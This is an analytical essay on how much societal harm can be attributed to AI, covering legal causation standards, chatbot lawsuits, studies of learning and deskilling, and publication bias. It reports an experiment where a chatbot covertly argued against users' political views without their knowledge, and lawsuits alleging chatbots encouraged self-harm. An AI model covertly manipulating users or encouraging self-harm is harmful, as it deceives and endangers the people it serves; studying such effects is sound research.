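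Where the evidence is statistical, courts have often required that the exposure more than double the risk, as Tian and Pearl report. The reasoning runs through the probability of necessity. A civil claim usually has to be more likely true than not, and since

$$PN \geq 1 - \frac{1}{RR}$$

when there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability above one half. Allen had this threshold in mind in 2004, when he remarked that the human share of heatwave risk was approaching the level at which a court might hold emitters responsible, according to Resilience's *Climate change culprits could face court* (2004).

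In the first version of the example, AI-driven displacement passes this test in a recession, with a relative risk of 2.5. It just fails without a recession, when the relative risk is exactly 2, and fails again over ten years of recession, when it is about 1.9. Failing the test doesn't show that the cause was probably harmless, because the formula gives only a lower limit on the probability that it did harm. For the soldiers with leukemia the relative risk is $24/18$, about 1.3, yet on one reading the radiation harmed all of them. Greenland and Robins therefore warn that the rule can be biased against the people who sue.

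The US senator Orrin Hatch proposed paying each victim the attributable fraction of the loss instead of all or nothing. When causes interact, this can pay victims more than they lost. If a riot does $10 million of damage and two parties each owe 60%, the victims collect $12 million. Greenland and Robins propose estimating separately the share of cases that needed only the first cause, only the second, or both, and then deciding who pays for the last group. They call that decision "a legal rather than a scientific problem". They wrote in 1988 that courts usually made the asbestos companies pay in full, even for victims who smoked. If the courts treated AI companies the same way, AI's share would rise from 40% in the equal split to 60%, and neither figure would be statistically wrong.

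The storyline approach has also been used in court. *Climate change attribution and legal contexts* (Lloyd and Shepherd, 2021) describes how the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth used it in *Juliana v. United States*, in which young Americans sued their government over climate change. He argued that warming had already harmed the plaintiffs or would do so. The courts dismissed the case without a trial, so his evidence was never tested at one.

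### What courts and lawmakers have done about AI

No court appears to have used any of these figures to decide how much of a society-wide harm is due to AI. The AI cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern individuals. Carro and Lagnado describe two American families who blame chatbots for the suicides of their teenage sons, and note that parents and regulators could also have acted differently. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that by June 2026 Florida had sued OpenAI, and that Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, had settled. Stan also reports that courts had refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, the law that shields American websites from liability for what their users post. Causation still has to be argued in each case, and a settlement leaves it undecided.

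The claim closest to the invented example is a California man's lawsuit from July 2026. He has bipolar disorder and says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. The illness and the chatbot may each have been necessary. If so, ChatGPT would still be a cause under the but-for test, and American courts generally don't excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually vulnerable. His lawyers also have a written record of the supposed cause, ChatGPT's messages to him, which nobody has for a riot.

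The nearest precedent is a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn it. California juries normally decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which is a looser test than requiring a probability of causation above one half. The verdict is evidence about how jurors see one young woman's case, but it does not show that social media explains the decline in American teenagers' mental health, the much larger claim that Felton examined.

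Jurors may not divide causation into shares. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to their story about bank fraud, people rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their rating of the user, but not of the AI. If people were dividing a fixed amount of causation, the AI's rating should have fallen too.

Lawmakers can avoid the question of shares, because they don't have to explain a past event. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in the autumn of 2026 a bipartisan group of US senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models that others misuse or that act on their own. The senators argued that liability would give companies a reason to prevent attacks. That argument depends on how much harm the companies could prevent, so it still holds if their share and everybody else's add up to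 120%.

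## Judging claims that AI weakens knowledge and reasoning

Researchers have to measure a harm before they can divide it among its causes. Governments count riots and jobs, but nobody keeps a count of how well a society knows things and reasons about them. Critics who blame AI for "epistemic decline" mean that this has worsened, but they often don't say in what way. The phrase covers at least five changes, which needn't go in the same direction. For example, a chatbot could make a pupil worse at algebra while correcting a few of the pupil's false beliefs.

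| Part of epistemic decline | What researchers can measure | Data from before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Skills people keep without AI | Scores on supervised tests | Decades of school tests, but little on most adult skills |
| Accuracy of beliefs | Answers to questions with a known answer | Scattered surveys that seldom repeat the same questions |
| Trust in sources | Surveys of trust in the press, science or government | Long series, some of them 50 years old |
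| Variety of ideas | How alike people's essays, designs or papers are | Archives of old texts, which researchers can still measure |
| Quality of the public record | Errors in samples of articles, references or court filings | Archives again, if somebody checks the samples |

Researchers can still build a baseline for the last two rows, because libraries and web archives keep what people wrote before 2022. But they can't go back and test how well lawyers drafted contracts unaided in 2019.

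An audit of the public record also has to establish what caused the errors it finds. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely cited 2025 meta-analysis that reported large learning gains from ChatGPT. Other researchers published a critical reanalysis within six days, but the journal took almost a year to retract the paper. The paper's error concerned the effects of AI, but nothing suggests that AI caused the error.

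### What pupils learn with a chatbot

Most of the research concerns skills. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practiced and then sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practiced with textbooks and notes, others with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and a third group with a version that gave hints and withheld the answer.

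Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam.

The 17% loss is smaller than it sounds. The textbook group averaged 32 out of 100 in the exam, so the loss was about 5 points, or a fifth of a standard deviation. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" and that the chatbot got the answer right only about half the time. The pupils didn't notice that they had learned less. But the exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment can show that pupils learned less from a session, but not that anyone lost a skill they already had.

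Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool and the rest could use none. Everyone then took a test unaided, and those who had been given access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher. They were still 0.21 ahead on another test a week later.

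What the students asked the AI to do is part of the explanation. Contractor and Reyes judged from the chat logs that 61% of the AI users had it explain things, 9% had it do the writing, and 27% did both. The gains faded for those who had it do the writing. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because students chose how to use the tool, and the keener ones may have preferred explanations.

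Time is the other important difference. Contractor and Reyes gave everybody the same amount of time, with a proctor in the room. At home, a student whose chatbot finishes the homework in five minutes may stop working.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths platform that more than four million students use each year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving a graph on the screen. Before ChatGPT's release, the gap in study time between the two kinds hardly changed, and if anything older students were slowing down on word problems. Over the eleven quarters after it, time on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% for college students, 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school pupils, but did not fall for fifth-graders.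 In supervised tests, response times for the two kinds did not diverge. It is hard to think of anything except AI use that would produce this pattern.

The evidence that the students also learned less is thinner. On supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 60% of word problems right, they would now get about 53%. That estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the plausible range runs from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall. The records start in mid-2020, so they cover little more than two years before ChatGPT, all during the pandemic.

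The odds rose by 85% on unsupervised tests. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no rival explanation predicts a fall under supervision and a rise without it. The rise is convincing evidence that students use AI during unsupervised tests, but much weaker evidence that practicing with AI caused the fall, because the researchers never saw who used AI, and their study-time data and test data come from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although it isn't obvious which result would benefit the company. FutureEd, an education think tank, counts the study among growing evidence that students skip the thinking, but notes that it doesn't settle how much harm this does.

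Trials of AI designed for teaching mostly report gains. Strohmaier and colleagues pool experiments on learning maths with generative AI and update the result every two months. In the November 2026 version, the average gain across 37 studies and 6,061 participants was 0.52 standard deviations, down from 0.57 in the previous version. The gains were larger where AI supplemented a teacher's lessons. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59.

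Some of these figures are easy to misread. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 for British pupils who revised science with an AI tutor. But 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more of them were in the comparison group than in the tutored group. The true gain is larger if the weakest pupils dropped out, because their absence makes the comparison group look too good, and smaller if the strongest did. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a gain of 0.15, but the trial tested whether adapting the order of problems to each student improves an AI tutor, not whether the tutor is better than no AI.

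"AI harms learning" therefore can't be true or false until the speaker has said which AI and how pupils use it.

### Whether adults lose skills they had

Experienced workers are the better test of lost skill because they had the skill to begin with. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. The clinics switched the software on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could see what the same 19 doctors found without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In a similar period afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients examined with the software off.

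Every clinic in the study got the software, so there is no way to tell whether detection would have fallen without it. Poland also suspended its national screening program on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many of these examinations as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, similarly warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

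The days with the software on provide a partial check. In randomized trials, such software raises detection by about eight percentage points, so one would expect those days to beat the old rate of 28.4%, but the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. This suggests that the patients or the workload had changed, though the drop from 28.4% could be chance, and doctors who rely on the software might also look less carefully while it is running. If AI did play a part, a lapse of attention is more likely than a loss of skill, because the doctors averaged 28 years' experience and three months seems too short to lose a skill practiced for that long.

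If the effect is real, it also undermines the usual way of measuring what AI adds. The software appears to add about three points when aided examinations are compared with unaided ones from the same months, but to subtract three when they are compared with examinations from the months before it arrived. Trials that compare aided and unaided work at the same clinic make the first comparison, so they would overstate the benefit.

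*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) made a broader claim from a smaller study. Its 54 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, 18 to a group, while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had the most trouble quoting from their own essays. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided, or the reverse. Those who gave up ChatGPT still showed some of the effects, which the researchers called "cognitive debt".

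Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists warned against reading too much into a study comparing people's brain activity with and without ChatGPT. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that its design needed about 159 participants. They also object that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they corrected for this. The researchers counted a connection between two points on the scalp when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer connections wasn't necessarily thinking less. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more connections than the group without tools.

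The quoting result is the easiest to understand and probably the least worrying. People find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write, but this result covers only one essay, and the worry is that using AI will make people do worse on the next. Contractor and Reyes had students write a second essay a week later without AI, and those who had been allowed to use it for the first did better by 0.24 standard deviations.

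Contractor and Reyes also summarize other studies of adults, which have mixed results. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar library scored substantially worse on a later test taken without AI. Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps people need some skill already to learn from watching AI do the work.

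### Beliefs, trust and variety

AI can change people's minds without making their beliefs less accurate, since it can also persuade them of things that are true. In nine trials, conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

There is little doubt that chatbots can persuade people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that a chat of about six minutes moved American voters by nearly four points on a hundred-point scale, and its full title mentions both real and fabricated facts. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations made people less confident in their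 political views for up to 21 days and never more confident. This loss of confidence could count as damage or as healthy doubt, depending on whether the views were right.

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers assigned people to talk politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people talk about whatever they like. They had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use a chatbot they built for four weeks, then divided them at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot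 openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller scale of attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

The obvious explanation is that people rarely gave the chatbot an opening. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction worked only through those conversations, the effect on the people it reached was

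$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations. This is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on the subject in a conversation, against 212 in the open one, and a remark in passing is easy to ignore.

The contrast between 1 and 21 probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and the effect shrank from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 in three weeks.

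There is less evidence about trust in sources, and the findings are mixed. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labeling a message as written by AI or by a human expert made no difference to how persuasive it was. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI. But according to *PAUSE* (2026), a review of research on relying on AI, people who suspected that AI had drafted an email trusted the sender less. People may well treat a policy argument differently from a message from a friend.

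Findings on whether AI makes people's work less varied also conflict. *PAUSE* describes an experiment in which novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an image search or worked without either, and often copied details from the AI's pictures. Contractor and Reyes found that essays by students with access to AI were no more alike than essays by students without it.

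### From an experiment to a society

An experiment on a few hundred people measures what happens to them when somebody else decides which tool they get. In ordinary life people choose, so the average effect depends on the mix of uses. Suppose that 60% of pupils use a chatbot as a tutor and gain 0.2 standard deviations, while 40% have it do their work and lose 0.2. The average change is

$$0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.04,$$

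a small gain. Swap the two shares and it becomes a small loss. Gains and losses of about this size appeared in the American and Turkish experiments, but neither tells us the shares for a whole country. The ALEKS records suggest that many students just want the answer when nobody is watching.

Effects also fade or build up. Take the social media result, where 60% of the shift survived for three weeks. If someone had a conversation like that every three weeks, and each one had the same effect, the shift would build towards a ceiling of

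$$\frac{0.168}{1 - 0.6} = 0.42$$

standard deviations, two and a half times the effect of one conversation. It would fade again once the conversations stopped. Lost learning may behave worse, since a pupil who never understood fractions will struggle with algebra. The fall in study time on ALEKS grew quarter by quarter, but that could mean either that the habit was getting stronger or that more students were taking it up.

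AI can also affect people who never use it. For instance, they may start to doubt whether a friend wrote the message they just received. *PAUSE* points out that this doubt makes personal writing less valuable for everyone. An experiment that compares users with non-users will miss this effect because it lowers trust in both groups.

Institutions' responses to AI can also make grades a misleading measure of learning. Grades may fall if a university replaces take-home essays with supervised exams, or rise if it keeps the essays, without any change in what students have learned. On ALEKS, supervised and unsupervised answers to the same kinds of problem moved in opposite directions after ChatGPT's release, so a researcher with only one series would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

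### Declines that began before chatbots

The average score of 13-year-olds on the US government's long-running maths test fell by 5 points between the 2012 round and the 2020 round, which ended before the pandemic. It fell by another 9 points in the autumn 2022 round, which was nearly over when ChatGPT came out, so chatbots can't explain either drop. School closures are the most likely cause of the second. The first coincided with the spread of smartphones among teenagers, but the timing alone doesn't show that phones caused it.

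Distrust of institutions is much older than ChatGPT. In 1976, 72% of Americans told Gallup pollsters that they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. By 2022 the figure was 34%, and by 2025 it was 28%. Trust therefore fell by 44 points, 38 of them before ChatGPT was released. If trust would otherwise have stayed at 34%, AI and everything else that happened after 2022 together account for the remaining 6 points, about a seventh of the total. If trust would have kept falling anyway, AI could explain even less. The same check for an earlier trend weakened some of the employment estimates.

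When a decline in scores began before AI, AI's effect isn't always smaller than it looks. Suppose scores have stayed flat, but without AI pupils would have regained 5 points as schools recovered from the pandemic. AI would then have left scores 5 points lower than they would otherwise have been, even though a graph of them would show no change.

Comparing the same students' work on word problems and graph problems helps, because phones and closed schools should affect both alike. But American pupils' reading scores fell over the same decade, and word problems need more reading than graph problems do. Weaker reading could therefore explain part of the fall in correct answers on the supervised ALEKS tests. It can't explain why students got faster at word problems at home, or better at them without supervision.

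### Slow harm and exaggerated fear

Some people think the harm is real but slow to show, and others think the fears go beyond the evidence. The two groups are often talking about different rows of the table. The first view is most convincing about skills and the second about misinformation, so it is reasonable to hold both.

The argument that AI causes slow harm starts from the fact that AI can hide a loss of skill. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models this mathematically. Each person has some ability to reason unaided and chooses how much of their thinking to hand over to AI. Their debt is the stock of work that they produced with AI and could not have produced or checked themselves. The output looks fine while the tool works, but the debt matters when the tool fails or makes a mistake that nobody can spot any longer. Practicing without AI reduces the debt, but people who see no problem have little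 reason to practice. A model can show only that this account is consistent. Evidence that it is happening has to come from studies like those of the Turkish pupils and the ALEKS students.

National averages would also hide harm that affected only some people. If a fifth of a country's pupils lost 0.2 standard deviations, the national average would fall by 0.04. On PISA, the international school tests, that is about 4 points, which most countries couldn't distinguish from chance. Averages for adults would be diluted too, because children who were ten when ChatGPT came out won't reach eighteen until 2030, and most people at work today learned their jobs before it existed.

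This argument, like the vaguer claims about drought and the Syrian war, can be used to explain away any lack of evidence. Its supporters can avoid this problem by saying what evidence they expect to see. If they are right, scores on supervised tests should fall first where pupils can most easily hand their work to a chatbot, and among the age groups that use chatbots most.

On misinformation, skeptics can point out that most of the alarming results come from conversations that researchers arranged. Velez and colleagues report that in one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude, and about 0.01% of conversations included a request for advice on how to vote. People who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged and so the hardest to persuade. A company that pushed harder would also risk detection, since even with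 restrained persuasion, users in the covert-persuasion group were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

AI persuasion could still be harmful. Few people had firm opinions on basic income, which should have made persuasion easier. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to persuade or feed it slanted sources. A one-point shift, if real, could decide a close election. False claims also reach people through channels other than chatbots, and an experiment on conversations can't measure the effect of AI-made images and videos on social media.

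## Allowing for which findings get published and repeated

People who look up the research on AI and jobs, or on AI and learning, see only part of it. Researchers run more analyses than they write up, journals reject some papers, and reporters cover a few of the rest. Publication bias is the tendency for striking or statistically significant results to reach print more often than others. If researchers, journals and reporters all prefer striking results, the findings that reach the public will tend to be further from the truth than the ones that don't, even if every researcher is honest.

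### How a filter turns 2% into 5%

Suppose that heavy use of AI by employers really does raise the number of protests by 2%, and that a hundred teams each try to measure this. Each estimate has a standard error of 2%, so about two thirds of the teams get a figure between 0% and 4%. By the usual convention, a result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 3.92%. Journals in this example publish only positive, significant results. With $Z$ for a standard bell-shaped variable, the chance that a team gets published is

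$$P(\hat\beta > 3.92) = P\!\left(Z > \frac{3.92 - 2}{2}\right) = P(Z > 0.96) \approx 0.17,$$

and the average of the published estimates is

$$2 + 2 \times \frac{\phi(0.96)}{P(Z > 0.96)} \approx 5,$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve at that point. About 17 teams publish, and they report on average an effect two and a half times too large. A team that got exactly the right answer, 2%, can't publish it.

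The damage depends on how precise the studies are.

| True effect | Standard error | Share of studies published | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 17% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 1% | 52% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 98% | 2.0% |
| 0% | 2% | 2.5% | 4.7% |

The last row shows that if AI had no effect on protest, the published studies would still report an average effect of 4.7%, almost the same as if the true effect were 2%. Far fewer studies would be published, but we couldn't use that to tell the two cases apart, because nobody knows how many teams looked for an effect.

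Pooling the published studies makes matters worse. The average of 17 such estimates has an apparent standard error of $2/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.5$, so a meta-analysis would put the effect between 4% and 6%, a narrow range that excludes the true value.

Real journals are less strict than this, and how strict they are varies by field. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine, environmental sciences, psychology* (2022) covers more than 68,000 meta-analyses. In economics, the median probability that an effect exists was 99.9% before correcting for selective publication and 29.7% after. In medicine, where researchers have worried about the problem for longer, it fell only from 38.0% to 29.7%. Effect sizes were most exaggerated in the environmental sciences, by a third of a standard deviation. Research on climate and conflict draws on both economics and environmental science,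 and most research on AI and jobs is economics.

Researchers can also filter their own results without noticing. Someone who studies AI and hiring has to choose an age group, a starting date, an exposure score and a set of controls. With three reasonable options for each, there are 81 versions of the same study. If AI had no effect and the researcher tried ten independent versions, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Versions that share data tend to give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. This can happen without cheating, because researchers check their code for mistakes after a strange result but often don't after an expected one.

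The press also selects which findings to repeat. Suppose ten of the hundred teams work in public and publish whatever they find, and a newspaper covers only the largest of their estimates. That estimate will be about 5.1% on average, so the headline would be wrong by as much as before, even though the journals had not selected among the results.

Qualifications also get lost when findings are repeated. In their slides, Burke and colleagues report that heat had less effect on homicide in Mexico after the government expanded a cash-transfer program. In *Climate change and conflict*, a column for general readers, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel add that heat's effect returned to its original level over the following five years. Anyone who saw only the slides would have a more favorable view of cash transfers.

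### Why the climate estimates may have fallen

As the number of studies doubled, the pooled estimate for temperature and group conflict fell from 11.3% to about 5%. Going by the table, we would expect roughly this drop if small early studies had to pass a filter to be published and larger later ones passed it more easily.

Selective publication is probably part of the explanation, but how large a part is hard to say. Making the average of Hsiang and colleagues statistically insignificant took more than 80 hypothetical unfavorable studies. But a filter as strict as the one in the example, with about five unpublished studies for each published one, would have hidden about 100 studies behind the 21 on group conflict. The actual filter must have been looser, because the critics found 12 statistically insignificant climate measures in published papers.

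There are at least three other explanations. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* reports that newer studies use finer data and often find small effects. Burke and colleagues also report that the size of the area and the length of the period affect the results. For example, a drought in one district may lead to fighting in the next, a connection that a study of whole countries can pick up but a study of small areas can miss. Heat may also have become less dangerous as African incomes rose, which would fit the weaker link after 2002. Finally, researchers may have started with the places where they most expected an effect, in which case later work elsewhere would lower the average even if every early estimate was right.

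Re-running an early study on the same years can't show which explanation is correct, because any luck in the original data is still there. New data from the same places would help more, though a smaller effect in later years could mean either that the first estimate was too high by chance or that those places had changed.

The figure people repeat also depends on where they read it. IGC's blog post *Does climate change cause conflict* says that the 2024 review found an increase of about 2.5% in violence between groups for a moderate worsening of the climate. In their column, Burke and colleagues expect group conflict to rise by 4.9% to 9.8% by 2050, which is also about 2.5% per standard deviation if places warm by two to four standard deviations by then. The 5% in the slides is the median for temperature alone. So "about 5%" could mean the effect of one unusually hot year or the low end of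 a projection for 2050, and a careless writer could easily confuse the two.

### Formal tests

Selective publication leaves a trace, because imprecise studies need large estimates to clear the bar and precise ones don't. In the table, studies with a standard error of 0.5% publish an average of 2.0%, and those with a standard error of 2% publish an average of 5.0%. Without the filter, all of them would average 2%. A common test therefore fits the line

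$$\hat\beta_j = \beta_0 + \gamma s_j + e_j$$

across studies $j$, where $\hat\beta_j$ is the estimate and $s_j$ its standard error. A positive $\gamma$ suggests a filter, and $\beta_0$ is the result one would expect from a study with no sampling error.

The corrected figure can also be wrong. The three averages in the table are for a true effect of 2%, but a line fitted to them gives a $\beta_0$ of about 0.9%, less than half the true value. Replacing the standard error with its square gives 1.9%. Small studies may also find larger effects for a legitimate reason, for example because researchers ran them where the effect really was strong.

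Laville and Mandon (2025), in *Internal conflicts and shocks*, looked for publication bias in 2,464 estimates from 64 recent studies of how changes in local income affect conflict in low- and middle-income countries. They found that studies that did not support the expected mechanism were less likely to be published. After they corrected for this, rises in farm income were still associated with less conflict. Falls in farm income and rises in income from mining and oil had no average effect on conflict.

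Publication bias is a problem for the best-known account of how drought leads to war, in which a failed harvest makes rebellion more attractive. *The 'shocking' origins of conflict in developing countries*, a post for policymakers by Laville and Mandon, reports that the bias is strongest for studies of farm income, especially when the shock has an environmental cause. Nearly 70% of the studies look at harmful shocks, and journals favor those that find more conflict after a fall in income. None of this shows that climate has no effect on conflict. Heat can make people more aggressive without affecting their income, and an average effect of zero can hide real effects in some countries. But the income explanation has less support than a count of published papers suggests.

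### Studying only the places where the harm happened

In 2018 Courtland Adams, Tobias Ide, Jon Barnett and Adrien Detges looked at which countries researchers on climate and conflict write about. They searched a database of mostly English-language journals for work published from 1990 to 2017. Kenya and Sudan came up most often, with 11 mentions each, followed by Egypt, and then India, Nigeria and Syria. Countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths since 1989 came up almost three times as often as others, holding other factors constant.

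Exposure to climate change had much less to do with which countries researchers studied. They had written nothing about 11 of the 20 countries at the top of two rankings of climate risk, among them Haiti, Honduras and the Philippines. Former British colonies were overrepresented, probably because they have better weather records. Adams and colleagues call this a streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

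Suppose that 40 of 100 countries have a drought and that 10 of the 100 have a civil war, 4 of them during a drought. A researcher who studies only the ten wars can write a plausible account of how drought contributed to four of them. But war broke out in 4 of the 40 countries with a drought and 6 of the 60 without one, which is 10% in both cases, so the drought made no difference. A researcher can find this out only by also counting the countries that stayed at peace.

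The article annoyed several people in the field. *Comment in Nature* (Hsiang 2018) reproduces the reply that Hsiang and Burke published in the journal. They saw no evidence that the uneven choice of countries had biased any result. They also objected to an editorial that called continued study of violent regions undesirable because it could stigmatize them. By that logic, they wrote, researchers should stop studying people at high risk of cancer.

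The cancer comparison is a good answer to the worry about stigma, but it answers the worry about bias only for some kinds of research. Many people at high risk of cancer never develop it, so researchers can compare them with those who do. A statistical study of Kenya can likewise compare peaceful years with violent ones, so it can measure the effect of heat there correctly, though the result may not apply to Honduras. A case study of a single war includes no peaceful cases, whereas large statistical studies include plenty, as Adams and colleagues acknowledged.

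Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, argued that correcting the sampling bias might well raise estimates of climate's effect on conflict. If researchers study only places above a certain level of violence, the drought-free places in their sample will be unusually violent, which narrows the gap between them and the places with droughts. Levy also pointed out that, of the papers cited as examples of bad case selection, one found no effect of climate on land conflicts in Mali and another concluded that people had exaggerated its role in the Middle East. An uneven choice of cases is therefore a reason to doubt the average estimate, but it doesn't tell us whether the average is too high or too low.

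People can easily make the same mistake with claims about AI. Someone who visits the French towns that had riots and asks whether young people there had trouble finding office work will surely find that some did, but the same is probably true of the towns that stayed quiet. Access to data also affects which places get studied. The best-known studies of AI and employment come from the United States and Denmark, where researchers can get detailed payroll or government records.

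### Who gains from which finding about AI

In the dispute over climate and conflict, most of the pressure favored finding a link, but with AI there is pressure both for and against finding one. A company that sells AI to employers benefits if people believe the software can do the work of staff, and so do campaigners who want limits on it. But the company benefits from a finding of no harm when a legislature is considering a tax on automation. Employers and politicians who have promised jobs may prefer that finding too.

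Two opposite publication filters don't cancel out. In the example with a true effect of 2%, someone who publishes only the studies that found significant harm reports an average of 5%, while someone who publishes only the studies that didn't reports an average of 1.4% and will probably describe it as "no effect". Readers of either set would be confident in a wrong estimate.

AI companies also hold much of the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for instance, relied on Anthropic's figures for how people in each occupation use Claude. Nothing suggests the figures are wrong, but outside researchers can't read the underlying conversations to check how Anthropic sorted them. A company can also decide not to release a breakdown it dislikes.

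Critics of the industry have interests too. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviews 28 of the studies on AI and jobs that news articles and opinion pieces cite most. It counts 13 that find significant job losses now or in the future, 13 that find the effect unclear, and 2 that expect new jobs to make up for any losses. More than half of the 13 studies that find significant losses used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do, sometimes the same model being evaluated, which is a reason for caution about exposure scores.

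TechEquity is a campaigning organization, though, and it ends its review by telling readers that they don't have to wait for a consensus before they act. Its count doesn't support its larger claim that alarming studies get the headlines while careful ones don't. It chose all 28 studies because the press cited them often, and the cautious ones make up as large a share as the alarming ones. A sample chosen this way also can't show what the rest of the research found. And if a reviewer counts caution as part of rigor, the most rigorous studies will be the most uncertain by definition.

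Sometimes the problem is worse than selective publication or coverage. In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company that had supposedly given its research teams an AI tool in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that 82% of them were less satisfied with their work. Two prominent MIT economists praised the paper, and major newspapers covered it.

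In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials research took doubts about the paper to the two economists, who passed them on to the university. That May, after an internal review, MIT said that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be taken down. Many people had wanted to believe the paper, which appealed both to optimists and to people who worry about work. It had a randomized design, but outsiders couldn't check the data because the company was anonymous. Anyone who had cited it in the previous six months was left with an unsupported claim.

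Overstatement is far more common than bad data. Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (2026) reports that Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues used language models to analyze almost 200,000 social science articles and found causal language in 46% of those they reviewed. These were cross-sectional studies, which observe people at a single point in time and can rarely establish what caused what. Overstatement has grown substantially over the past two decades.

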